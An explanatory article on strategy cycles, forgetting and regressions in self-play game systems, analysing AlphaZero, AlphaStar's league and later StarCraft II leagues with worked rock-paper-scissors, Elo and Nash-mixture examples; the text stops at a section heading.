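# Strategy cycles and regressions reported in large self-play game systems

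## How self-play works and how it can go backwards

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or past copies of itself rather than against people or other programs. IBM researchers used it for the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992. By the end of 2019 it had also produced strong players of Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Quake III, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, according to DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II system, *AlphaStar* (2019). Self-play does not guarantee improvement, though. Training can cycle through the same strategies, a discarded tactic can become effective again, and a later version of a program can lose to an earlier one. Developers of systems for StarCraft II, Stratego, Dota 2, Capture the Flag, Go and chess have described such setbacks, or their precautions against them, mostly in work from 2017 to 2022.

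### Learning from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions, not from examples of correct play. In a game, the reward is usually a number given at the end for a win or a loss. The program chooses actions according to its policy, which in these systems is a neural network that takes in the state of the game and outputs a probability for each available action. After a batch of games, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase future reward. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable, and the others become less probable.

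The StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag systems learned this way, without looking ahead through possible moves. Feedback is sparse, and a StarCraft agent takes thousands of actions before it receives a win or loss signal.

Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that in a two-player game, the environment a program learns from is its opponent. In self-play, that opponent is the program itself, so it is about the right strength at every stage. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a program learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent, because once the win rate is close to 100%, no small change to the weights affects it. The drawback of self-play is that the opponent changes whenever the program does.

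### Adding tree search

In Go and chess, the rules determine exactly which position follows from any move, so a program can also look ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that has one network with two outputs. The policy head proposes moves by giving each a probability, and the value head predicts the result of the game from the current position.

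AlphaZero ran 800 rollouts of a tree search before each move in its training games. Each rollout starts at the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that have done well so far, moves that the policy head rates highly and moves that few earlier rollouts have tried. When it reaches a new position, the value head estimates the game's result, and the search uses that estimate to update the average for each move along the path. In a simple example from Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the network at first rates a move that wins a pawn highest, but the search finds a dangerous reply and most of the later rollouts go to a safer move. Each move's final share of the rollouts is usually a better guide to good play than the policy head's initial rating.

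Those shares become the lesson for the policy head, and the final result becomes the lesson for the value head. Training makes this quantity as small as it can:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1), $v$ is the value head's prediction, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the search's shares and $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy head's probabilities. The last term penalises large weights $\theta$ to limit overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that predictions on new ones get worse. Apart from the rules of the game, all the information used in training comes from the program's own play, so the program can't learn from situations that never arise in its games.

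### The loop of games and updates

Self-play training is a loop, with or without search. The current network plays games, which are stored. The trainer draws positions from the stored games to update the network, and the updated network plays the next games.

Plaat gives the figures for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. Each round produced 25,000 games, with 1,600 rollouts per move. The trainer sampled positions evenly from the latest 500,000 games, or 20 rounds of play, which are called the training window or replay buffer. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, so each game left the window after about a tenth of the run. After that, anything the network had learned from the game remained only in its weights.

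The length of the window is a matter of judgement. Braun, who trained a chess network for two and a half days on a single eight-GPU machine, let the window grow from 600,000 positions towards 20 million, so that weak early games dropped out quickly and later training drew on more varied play. He also limited training to an average of four uses of each new position. If games came in too slowly, training paused, because a fast trainer would otherwise reuse the same positions more often and risk overfitting.

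The other setting that matters throughout is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A higher rate changes the network faster, but each batch can then undo more of what the network learned from earlier batches. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero at a rate of 0.2 and cut it tenfold three times, to 0.0002.

AlphaGo Zero had a safeguard that AlphaZero removed. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to score 55% against the best one so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero always used the latest weights to generate games, so a bad update could immediately affect the training data.

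### Cycle, forgetting, regression

A checkpoint is a copy of a system saved at one moment of its training. Developers test whether training is working by playing checkpoints against each other or against outside opponents, and the results can reveal several faults.

A strategy cycle is a loop in which each new strategy beats the one before it, yet an earlier one beats the latest. Such results are non-transitive, as when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Forgetting means that a system can no longer beat opponents or handle positions that it could earlier in training. A regression is a measured drop in strength from one checkpoint to a later one, whatever the cause.

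Forgetting, cycles and regressions overlap, but none implies the others. Forgetting can cause a cycle, and DeepMind describes the result as an agent "chasing its tail". But a network can also forget how to play a rare type of position and still beat every predecessor if none of them steers the game toward it. A regression can also happen without a cycle. If the learning rate is too high for a while, checkpoints 50, 60 and 70 might each come out weaker than the last. Then 60 would lose to 50, 70 would lose to 60, and 70 would lose to 50 by a wider margin. A single ranking, with each checkpoint below the one before it, fits all three results. In a cycle, the latest checkpoint beats its predecessor and loses only to particular older versions, so whether anyone records a fall depends on which opponents they choose.

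### Rock-paper-scissors as self-play

Self-play can cycle even in rock-paper-scissors. For example, version 1 might play rock 75% of the time, and paper and scissors 12.5% each.

Version 2 trains against copies of version 1, which favours rock. Paper wins most often, so the updates make paper more probable, and training stops when version 2 favours paper as heavily as version 1 favours rock. Version 2 scores about 70% against version 1, counting a draw as half a win. Version 3 trains only against version 2, learns to favour scissors, and scores about 70% against it. Version 4 trains only against version 3 and learns to favour rock, which makes it the same player as version 1.

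This happens without any bug. Each version learned a correct answer to the opponent it had, and each would have easily passed AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate. The mistake is an assumption behind self-play that Balduzzi and colleagues spell out: a version that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor beat. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) confirms the toy calculation by experiment, reporting that plain self-play on a repeated form of the game produced a clearly cyclic run of policies.

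### How ratings hide the loop

Developers usually plot progress as an Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that rating differences predict win rates. A player rated $d$ points above another is expected to score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Conversely, a score of $p$ corresponds to a rating difference of $400 \times \log_{10}(p/(1-p))$, so a score of 70% corresponds to about 147 points.

Now suppose that the developers test each new version only against the one before it and add up the differences.

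| Version | Favours | Score against predecessor | Rating (approx.) | Predicted score against version 1 | Actual score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | paper | 70% | +147 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | scissors | 70% | +294 | 84% | 30% |
| 4 | rock | 70% | +441 | 93% | 50% |

After three steps the curve has risen about 441 points, but the player is back where it began. A second lap would add the same again. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the premise that a single number can express each player's skill, which *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) states at the outset.

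In real training runs, a new version usually gains some general strength and also learns some tricks that work only against its predecessor. Both help it beat that predecessor, so the curve rises faster than general strength does.

Matches between distant versions remove the inflation. If the rock, paper and scissors players all play each other, each scores 50% overall and all three get the same rating. The equal ratings correctly show no progress, but they don't reveal the loop, though researchers have methods for separating the cyclic part of a results table from the ranked part. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaZero from a tournament that included its iterations and an outside program. Braun tested his chess network against Stockfish 13, a conventional engine, at fixed limits on the engine's search, and kept those games out of the training data. A chain of matches between neighbouring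 versions can't inflate results against a fixed outside opponent, but those results cover only one opponent, and a network may get worse against other styles while its score against that one holds.

### Training against the whole past

An obvious fix is to train against earlier versions as well as the latest one. In fictitious self-play, each new version learns the best reply it can find to a uniform mix of all past versions. George Brown proposed the underlying idea, fictitious play, in 1951.

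Suppose again that the game is rock-paper-scissors, but each player always makes the same move, and any tie between best replies is settled by switching to a new move. Version 1 plays rock, so version 2 plays paper. The pool is now half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best reply, since it beats one half and draws with the other, so version 3 plays paper too. The next three versions play scissors, then three play rock, then three play paper, and so on. The new versions keep cycling, but the pool approaches an even mix of the three moves. After nine versions it holds four rocks, two papers and three scissors. After 99 it holds 34, 32 and 33. The best counter to the pool wins more games than it loses, by one game in nine after nine versions and one in 99 after 99.

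In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, how much the best counter wins against a mix is a complete measure of that mix's weakness. Each new version is the best counter, so adding it addresses the mix's worst weakness, and because it makes up only $1/n$ of the pool, it can't shift the whole mix to a new weakness. This is only the intuition. Robinson proved convergence in 1951, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) recounts. With more than two players, or with payoffs that don't cancel out, convergence holds only for certain classes of game.

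The convergence guarantee applies only to the average strategy, so version 99 alone still plays rock every time and loses every game to paper. Heinrich and Silver dealt with this by giving each agent two networks, one that learns a best reply and another that learns to imitate the agent's own average past behaviour. The average must also cover the agent's whole past. When Heinrich and Silver kept the record of an agent's behaviour in a sliding window of fixed size, instead of a sample drawn from its whole history, training on a small poker game diverged. Go and chess systems usually train on a window of recent games, so they lose that part of the guarantee.

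An agent that trains against a uniform mix also spends much of its time on old, weak opponents. DeepMind found fictitious self-play insufficient for StarCraft and chose opponents by priority instead.

### The Nash mixture

If no single version is best, one can still look for the best combination of versions. The Nash mixture of a set of players is the mix that no player in the set can beat on average. The invented example below shows the row player's score against each column for four checkpoints.

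| | A | B | C | D | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D loses to everyone. The mixture is 20% A, 40% B, 40% C and no D. In the last column, A's score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 50. B and C get equal weight even though C has the highest average score against the other three (67%) and B has the lowest among A, B and C (60%), because B is the only one that beats C.

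Duplicate players can skew Elo ratings but not the Nash mixture. Adding a second copy of A to the pool would raise C's average, but in the mixture the two copies would split A's 20%, leaving the other shares unchanged. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) therefore proposes rating players by the Nash mixture.

A developer can also train each new agent against the current mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues compared this with fictitious self-play and plain self-play on two games that they chose for being strongly cyclic. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and the higher bid takes each area. Plain self-play came last in both games, and the other two did about equally well. (A variant that trains each agent only against the members of the mixture that it already beats or ties did better than either.)

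However, that comparison set only the *final* agent from self-play against whole populations from the other methods. When the researchers let self-play keep all its old checkpoints, it still came last in the other game but finished slightly ahead of both rivals in Blotto. The 2020 comparison on repeated rock-paper-scissors reported the same surprising result and offered the plausible explanation that a cycling system soon discovers rock, paper and scissors, which are all a Nash mixture needs. So a cycling run may leave a good set of checkpoints, even though the latest is easy to beat.

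The mixture protects only against players in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a seemingly thoroughly beaten agent may belong to a loop whose other members nobody has found yet.

### How much cycling theory predicts

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player zero-sum game between trainable agents splits into a transitive part, in which a single rating per agent determines every result, and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses against all the others cancel out. Self-play suits the transitive part, so it matters how large the cyclic part is in games people actually play. Balduzzi and colleagues expect cycles to be common in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker and StarCraft.

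*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling among players of that strength. The paper hypothesizes that real games are narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, very wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. It also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but the construction is artificial. Each strategy uses its first stones to encode its own identity, reads the opponent's code, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged table. No training run would produce such players, and the paper classes them as weak. The theorem shows that cycles exist in Go in enormous numbers, but it doesn't show that a learning system will fall into one.

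In their experiments, they generated about 1,000 players for each of most of the games, using search programs of different depths, some of them built to lose. They then simulated learning with a fixed-size population, replacing the oldest member each time with the *weakest* player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies in all the real games, but above a critical size, training nearly always reached the strongest players. No population was large enough in an artificial game that is cyclic throughout, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive one.

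The evidence is limited because the Go board was 3×3 and the StarCraft players came from AlphaStar's own training, which its developers had designed to counter cycling. Choosing the weakest successful replacement is also deliberately pessimistic.

The hypothesis predicts that a large system that starts high on the spinning top, because it has tree search or has first learned to imitate human games, should need less protection against cycles than one that starts in the wide middle. Czarnecki and colleagues place several well-known systems on the top, but they infer each position from how elaborate the system's training method was. They also assume that the hypothesis is true and that the systems came close to the best possible play, so the placements can't test the hypothesis. A test would need results of games between checkpoints of the systems themselves.

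## AlphaStar: discarded rushes and a league built against cycles

During the main training run of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, in 2019, DeepMind saved almost 900 checkpoints and played them against each other. The results give some idea of how well DeepMind's precautions against cycling worked.

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players see only what is near their own units and must scout to learn more. Most armies have a counter, so a player who prepares for the wrong attack can lose to a weaker opponent.

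### Rushes that went out of favour

The version that DeepMind announced in January 2019 played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. Its first agents had learned to imitate human games and already beat the game's built-in "Elite" program 95% of the time. DeepMind then spent 14 days running a league, a pool of current agents and frozen copies that supplies training opponents. New agents branched off from existing ones, each with its own goal, such as beating a particular rival, or beating a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit.

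Early in training, agents in the league favoured rushes, which are attacks launched before the opponent has proper defences. DeepMind named one rush that used Photon Cannons, gun towers that the attacker builds next to the enemy's base. It also named one that used Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that can win the game outright if the enemy can't detect them. As training went on, the agents dropped these risky attacks. Some later agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, and some sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying raider, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

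DeepMind doesn't report that any discarded strategy came back. That alone doesn't show that the agents improved, because agents that no longer face rushes might lose the ability to stop them, and rushes would then work again.

One of DeepMind's charts plots the units that the league's Nash mixture built on each day of training, and the blend of Stalkers, Adepts, Disruptors and other units keeps changing. Another plots the Nash mixture itself, with most of the weight on the newest agents throughout training. DeepMind concluded that the league had made "continual progress against all previous competitors".

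The chart of the mixture is the better evidence. If a cannon rush from day 2 had beaten everything in the league on day 12, the mixture for day 12 would have had to include it. But one member that reliably beats the rush can be enough to keep it out. Suppose new agent N wins 30% of its games against the old rush, new agent R wins 95%, and N and R are evenly matched. An equal mix of N and R scores 62.5% against the rush, so the rush gets no weight even though it beats N. The chart therefore supports the claim that the league as a whole could beat its old strategies, but it doesn't show that each new agent could.

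The chart of units is weaker evidence because very different plans can use the same units. A similar chart in DeepMind's later paper covers 17 kinds of unit but not Photon Cannons, which are buildings, so it wouldn't directly show the return of a cannon rush.

### The camera prototype's loss to MaNa

In December 2018, agents from this league won all ten games against two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind drew a different agent from the Nash mixture for each game, so neither player could study an agent in one game and beat it in the next.

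Those ten agents could see every visible part of the map at once. DeepMind then trained a prototype for seven days that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, the agent built a mass of Stalkers, and MaNa scouted carefully and answered with Immortals. MaNa won even though the agent's estimated rating was over 7,000, well above his on DeepMind's chart.

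One game against a briefly trained prototype shows that an agent can have a very high rating inside its own league and still lose to a well-chosen counter, but it gives no evidence about whether the league was cycling.

In October 2019, DeepMind explained why it had redesigned the league, using Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals as a StarCraft version of rock-paper-scissors. Some strategies are easier than others to improve by trial and error, so a naive learner concentrates on those. The neglected strategies then look less and less effective, so the learner has even less reason to practise them. To counter this, DeepMind added agents whose only purpose was to expose weaknesses, and kept the learners close to human play so that they wouldn't forget strategies.

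### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the redesigned league in full. The run trained 12 agents at once for 44 days. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. An exploiter looks for weaknesses in other agents and doesn't need to be strong in general.

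| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies while the exploiter is losing badly | All past players |
| Frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
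| Reset to the imitation network | Never | Every time a copy joins | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

The main agents are the agents DeepMind wanted to make strong. A main exploiter is trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Once it succeeds or runs out of time, a frozen copy stays in the league and the exploiter starts again from the network that imitates human games. League exploiters are trained to find strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither type of exploiter has to be robust, and a strategy that beats the main agents but loses to almost everything else is still useful for training.

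The resets also give discarded strategies a way back. An exploiter that restarts from human-like play could rediscover an early rush, and if the main agents had forgotten how to stop it, the rush would soon enter the league as a frozen opponent. (This is an inference from the rules, as Vinyals and colleagues don't describe such a case.)

Czarnecki and colleagues give a theoretical reason for wanting this variety. They sort a game's strategies into layers by finding the Nash mixture, removing every strategy in it, and repeating the process with those that remain. They prove that if the training pool contains every member of some layer, any new player that beats the whole pool must belong to a higher layer. If a member is missing, the learner might only switch to another strategy in the same layer. Exploiters are a practical attempt to find the missing members, though nobody could check whether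 a StarCraft league contains a complete layer.

To counter forgetting directly, the main agents' schedule reserves 15% of games for matches against past main exploiters and against older main players that the agent can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, these games go to self-play. The paper doesn't report how often the league found forgotten players, which would have been a direct record of forgetting over the 44 days.

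Human games provided a further safeguard. Training penalized every agent when its choices moved away from those of the imitation network. In some training games, main agents also received rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, including the order in which the player built the first 20 units and buildings.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

Instead of the even draw of fictitious self-play, Vinyals and colleagues used prioritised fictitious self-play, which makes an opponent more likely to come up the more often it wins. Agent $A$ meets frozen player $B$ from the candidate set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

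$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

Here $x$ is the agent's win rate against the opponent, and $p$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. For example, if the agent beats three opponents 95%, 60% and 30% of the time and $p = 2$, their weights are $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.7^2 = 0.49$, which add up to 0.6525. Dividing each weight by this total gives the third row of this table.

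| Rule | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | Opponent beaten 60% of the time | Opponent beaten 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $(1-x)^1$ | 4.3% | 34.8% | 60.9% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 0.4% | 24.5% | 75.1% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 9.5% | 48.2% | 42.2% |

The paper's description of the rule leaves $p$ open. An open-source reimplementation, DI-engine's *starcraft player*, uses a squared weighting when it selects forgotten players.

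The benefit is greatest in a large league. Suppose an agent beats 800 past players 95% of the time but wins only 30% of its games against one exploiter. If opponents were drawn with equal probability, the agent would face the exploiter in about one game in 800. It could ignore the weakness, which would lower its average win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With $p = 2$, the agent faces the exploiter in about 20% of games, so it has to deal with it. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as roughly maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average.

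The rule also corrects for forgetting. An opponent that always loses has a weight of zero and drops out of training, so the agent could slowly lose the ability to beat it. But the league keeps re-estimating the win rates between players, using extra games played on separate machines. When an old opponent starts to win again, its weight goes up and the agent trains against it more.

The last row of the table shows an alternative weighting for main exploiters and struggling main agents. It gives most weight to opponents at about the agent's own level, because an agent learns little from games it has almost no chance of winning.

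### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system by removing or changing them, in a much smaller set-up than the full league. They used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and $10^{10}$ training steps, which a main agent in the full league would have completed in about two and a half days. Unless a test required otherwise, they trained only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and the prioritised rule.

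The paper reports an Elo rating and a measure of forgetting for each of four ways of choosing opponents. The Elo rating is calculated against a fixed set of test agents. Forgetting is measured by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
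| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half plain, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play looks almost as good as the mixed scheme on Elo. AlphaStar's Elo formula uses $e$ where the usual one uses 10, so the 21-point gap predicts a score of only about 51% for the mixed scheme. But plain self-play's average of 46% means that it typically lost more often than not to at least one past version, while the mixed scheme typically won 71% of its games against even its most difficult past version.

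The prioritised rule alone hardly reduced forgetting compared with drawing past versions evenly (70% against 69%), although it added 130 Elo points. In this test, most of the protection against forgetting came from playing past versions at all, and the prioritised rule mainly sped up learning. Adding self-play sped it up further. The short training run probably favoured fast learners, so the ratings don't show what level fictitious self-play would have reached after 44 days.

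The 46% figure is the clearest measurement of a setback in the AlphaStar work, but it doesn't establish a cycle, because the paper doesn't report which past version was hardest to beat. If it was usually a much older version that the intermediate versions had beaten, the agent was cycling. If it was usually the version just before, the agent may only have become weaker for a while.

Adding exploiters also improved the main agents, which reached 1,540 Elo when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which may have favoured main agents that had trained with similar opponents. The researchers also measured relative population performance, the result when two whole leagues play each other and each uses its best mixture of players. This rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%, a much larger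 improvement than the one in Elo. That would be expected if exploiters mainly help the main agents fix weaknesses.

Human data made an even larger difference to strength. An agent that learned without it reached 149 Elo, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" program. Starting from the imitation network brought the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and following human strategies raised it to 1,540. The penalty alone added 380 points, against 284 for both types of exploiter together. The penalty also pulls every agent toward the same fixed model of human play, which should make strategy cycles less likely. The league therefore can't be credited with all of AlphaStar's stability, but the paper doesn't report the forgetting measure with and without human data, so the two effects can't be separated.

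### The case for "does not cycle or regress"

Vinyals and colleagues concluded from the full run that the Nash mixture gave little weight to old players, "suggesting that the learning algorithm does not cycle or regress". They are more cautious in the chart's caption, writing that the latest strategies largely dominate earlier ones "without much forgetting or cycling".

The chart shows the main agents over the 44 days. Player 40, for example, joined on day 20 and was in the mixture for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it. In a strategy cycle, some old players would regain weight in the mixture when their strategies became effective again.

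As with the January chart, one member of the mixture can cover for another's weakness, and here the members also belong to different races. A new Protoss agent might keep an old strategy out of the mixture even if the new Terran agent can't beat it, but the Terran agent would still have that weakness in a real match. The chart also numbers only main agents, so it doesn't show what happened among the exploiters.

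Other results support the same conclusion. The main agents' ratings against the whole league rose steadily for all three races. DeepMind also trained agents outside the league to follow 17 chosen strategies, including a cannon rush. As training continued, the main agents beat a larger share of these strategies in more than 80 of 160 games. This is useful evidence because the league hadn't trained against those agents, and agents in the January league had stopped using the cannon rush. The paper gives only the overall share, though, with no separate curve for the cannon rush.

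The main exploiters got weaker over the run, which is technically a regression but probably a good sign. Each one restarted from the same imitation network and had limited time to find a weakness in the main agents. Later exploiters probably did worse because the main agents had fewer weaknesses to find.

All of this evidence comes from one league. Vinyals and colleagues count the three races as independent experiments, but the agents for all three trained against each other in the same run, so the results don't show whether a second league would have behaved the same way.

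### Three million loops

The main evidence on the other side is a count of rock-paper-scissors loops in the results table for the league's players. Vinyals and colleagues counted loops of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 loops with at least one exploiter and around 200 with only main agents.

A league of about 900 players contains about 121 million sets of three, so the loops with exploiters make up about 2.5% of them. If every match-up had a clear winner decided by a coin toss, 25% of the sets would be loops. The league is much more orderly than that, although the comparison slightly overstates the difference because many match-ups don't reach the 70% threshold.

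The raw counts of 3,000,000 and 200 also exaggerate the difference between the groups, because far more sets include an exploiter. Player 40 joined on day 20, so each main agent probably added about two copies a day, or around 260 for all three over the run. Those copies would form about 2.9 million sets of three. On this estimate, about one set in 15,000 is a loop among main agents, compared with one in 40 when exploiters are involved. Main agents were still far less prone to loops, but by a factor of several hundred rather than the 15,000 implied by the raw counts.

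We also can't infer the number of setbacks from the number of loops. Suppose that main player 10 beats main player 80, but that the 69 players between them all beat player 10 and lose to player 80. That one upset creates 69 loops, one for each player in between. Three such upsets would produce about 200 loops. So the main agents may have had only a handful of serious failures against older versions, or many smaller ones.

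The count also depends on the threshold. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, each version scored about 69.5% against the one before, so even that perfect loop would narrowly miss being counted. Some of the loops in the league may result as much from the races as from learning, for instance if Terran players tended to beat Zerg, Zerg to beat Protoss and Protoss to beat Terran on the maps used. The paper doesn't break the count down by race. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the analysis used around 130 million games. Spread evenly, that would be over 300 for each pair of players, and an evenly matched pair would almost never produce a 70–30 result over that many games.

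*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a way to measure how much of a results table is cyclic without counting individual loops. Its method was better at predicting the results of new match-ups in several real games, including StarCraft II, which suggests that the cyclic part of these games is more than noise.

The loops among exploiters are consistent with the claim that training didn't cycle. Exploiters are specialists that often restart from scratch, so loops among them are expected. A loop in the results table means that the league contains strategies that counter each other, whereas in a training cycle the learner itself keeps moving from one of those strategies to the next. For the main agents, the 200 loops show that some older copies convincingly beat newer players, since every loop of three must include at least one such result. This rules out a literal reading of "does not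 cycle or regress", but it is compatible with the caption's "without much".

Later studies of the same table broadly agree. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, analysed all 888 players and found the league much closer to artificial games with a clear ranking than to rock-paper-scissors. After removing the weakest groups, they found a series of progressively stronger agents and one outlier that clearly beat several of those groups. They don't say whether the outlier was a main agent or an exploiter. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) examined the table at successive stages of training and found broad support for the spinning-top picture.

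Omidshafiei and colleagues caution that the table describes AlphaStar's training and not StarCraft II itself, because DeepMind trained these players to win, not to explore the range of possible strategies. The small number of cycles among main agents therefore can't show that StarCraft II has few cycles among its strongest strategies. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, and one of them, Czarnecki, had helped build AlphaStar, so their analysis isn't an independent check.

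### Games against strangers

AlphaStar's best-known result is that its final agents rated above 99.8% of ranked players on StarCraft's official online service. This shows that their strategies worked well against people, not only against other agents in the league. But the matches didn't test whether an opponent could find a weakness and keep exploiting it.

DeepMind had the agents play anonymously, and the service chose the opponents. Players identified an earlier version's account after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped that evaluation. It spread the final agents' games over several accounts, partly to avoid identification. The final agent for each race played only 30 games in this last round. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

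Repeated play would be the most revealing test of an agent trained against exploiters, because a person who studied the agent could do the same job as a main exploiter, using strategies the league might never have produced. DeepMind's announcement of the final results included a comment from MaNa, who praised the games but said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

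## Later StarCraft and Stratego systems that guarded against cycling

Between 2020 and 2023, three teams built StarCraft II leagues modelled on AlphaStar's, using far less computing power. All three cite StarCraft's strategy cycles as a reason for using a league, but none reports cycling among its own agents. They did observe that their exploiters were weak and had difficulty finding strategies that worked well against the main agent. Two Stratego systems, from 2022 and 2025, don't use a league. Their developers guarded against cycling by changing how the agent learns.

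### TStarBot-X: a league that lost its variety

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) described a Tencent system that played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. It ran on 288 GPUs and processed training data at about one-fiftieth the rate of AlphaStar's league. The team first copied AlphaStar's training method, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all the agents had gradually come to build only the same five units. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had produced much the same mix.

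The main cause was that the exploiters had too little training time. AlphaStar's exploiters could restart from the imitation network and challenge the main agent within a day or two. At Tencent's scale, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted.

Han and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the imitation network on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from those versions. They started others from earlier exploiters that could still beat the main agent or come close. They also wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to add after seeing enemy aircraft.

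Han and colleagues compared the units the two leagues used, not their wins. The new league kept a much wider range of units and buildings, partly because its six starting networks had been trained on those strategies. The other league's narrow mix may not have been a fault, since they found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four kinds of unit in its published games against human Zerg players.

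Han and colleagues found that prioritised fictitious self-play was enough for an agent to keep beating its own older versions, so the copied league's problem was not a regression either. On day 33 of the full run, the main agent won more than half its games against almost all of the league's 117 agents.

Han and colleagues did see the main agent overreact to one opponent. A strong exploiter would wall off its base and then attack early with Mutalisks, which fly. For a time, the main agent responded to any wall by building anti-air defences before it had seen any flying units. This could start a strategy cycle if another opponent then took advantage of the wasted defences, but Han and colleagues don't describe that happening.

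### StarCraft Commander: exploiters that start from the main agent

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, which trained only on Terran against Terran on one map. Each agent learned from about 800 steps per second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. The team reports that ordinary self-play was "insufficient" for StarCraft but gives no data, so readers can't tell whether self-play cycled or just learned too slowly.

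As the league grew, training an exploiter from the imitation network took longer. Wang and colleagues noticed that when the main agent had to follow a particular human strategy, it won 35% to 65% of its games against its unrestricted self, depending on the strategy. Their solution, agent branching, was to start an exploiter from the main agent and reward it for following one chosen strategy, such as the most successful one. Exploiters rewarded only for winning, for example, rarely became good at the Reaper rush, an early attack. Once branching produced an exploiter that could carry out the rush competently, the main agent learned to stop it, even when people used it.

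Wang and colleagues don't report a league trained without branching, so they can't say how much branching helped. The closest evidence is a chart of three main agents, all of which ended above 1,500 Elo. The first trained for 58 days. The second joined about 15 days later, starting from the imitation network, and caught up in about 15 days. The third also trained for only 15 days, but it branched from the first and so started with much of that agent's strength.

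The team says these ratings come from matches between consecutive models, so they could keep rising even if an agent were cycling through the same strategies. Games against people are better evidence, though there were few of them. StarCraft Commander won 17 of 20 test games and then beat two professionals 2–0 each in June 2020. In some of the test games, the team asked players to try unorthodox attacks.

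### ROA-Star: what weak exploiters can hide

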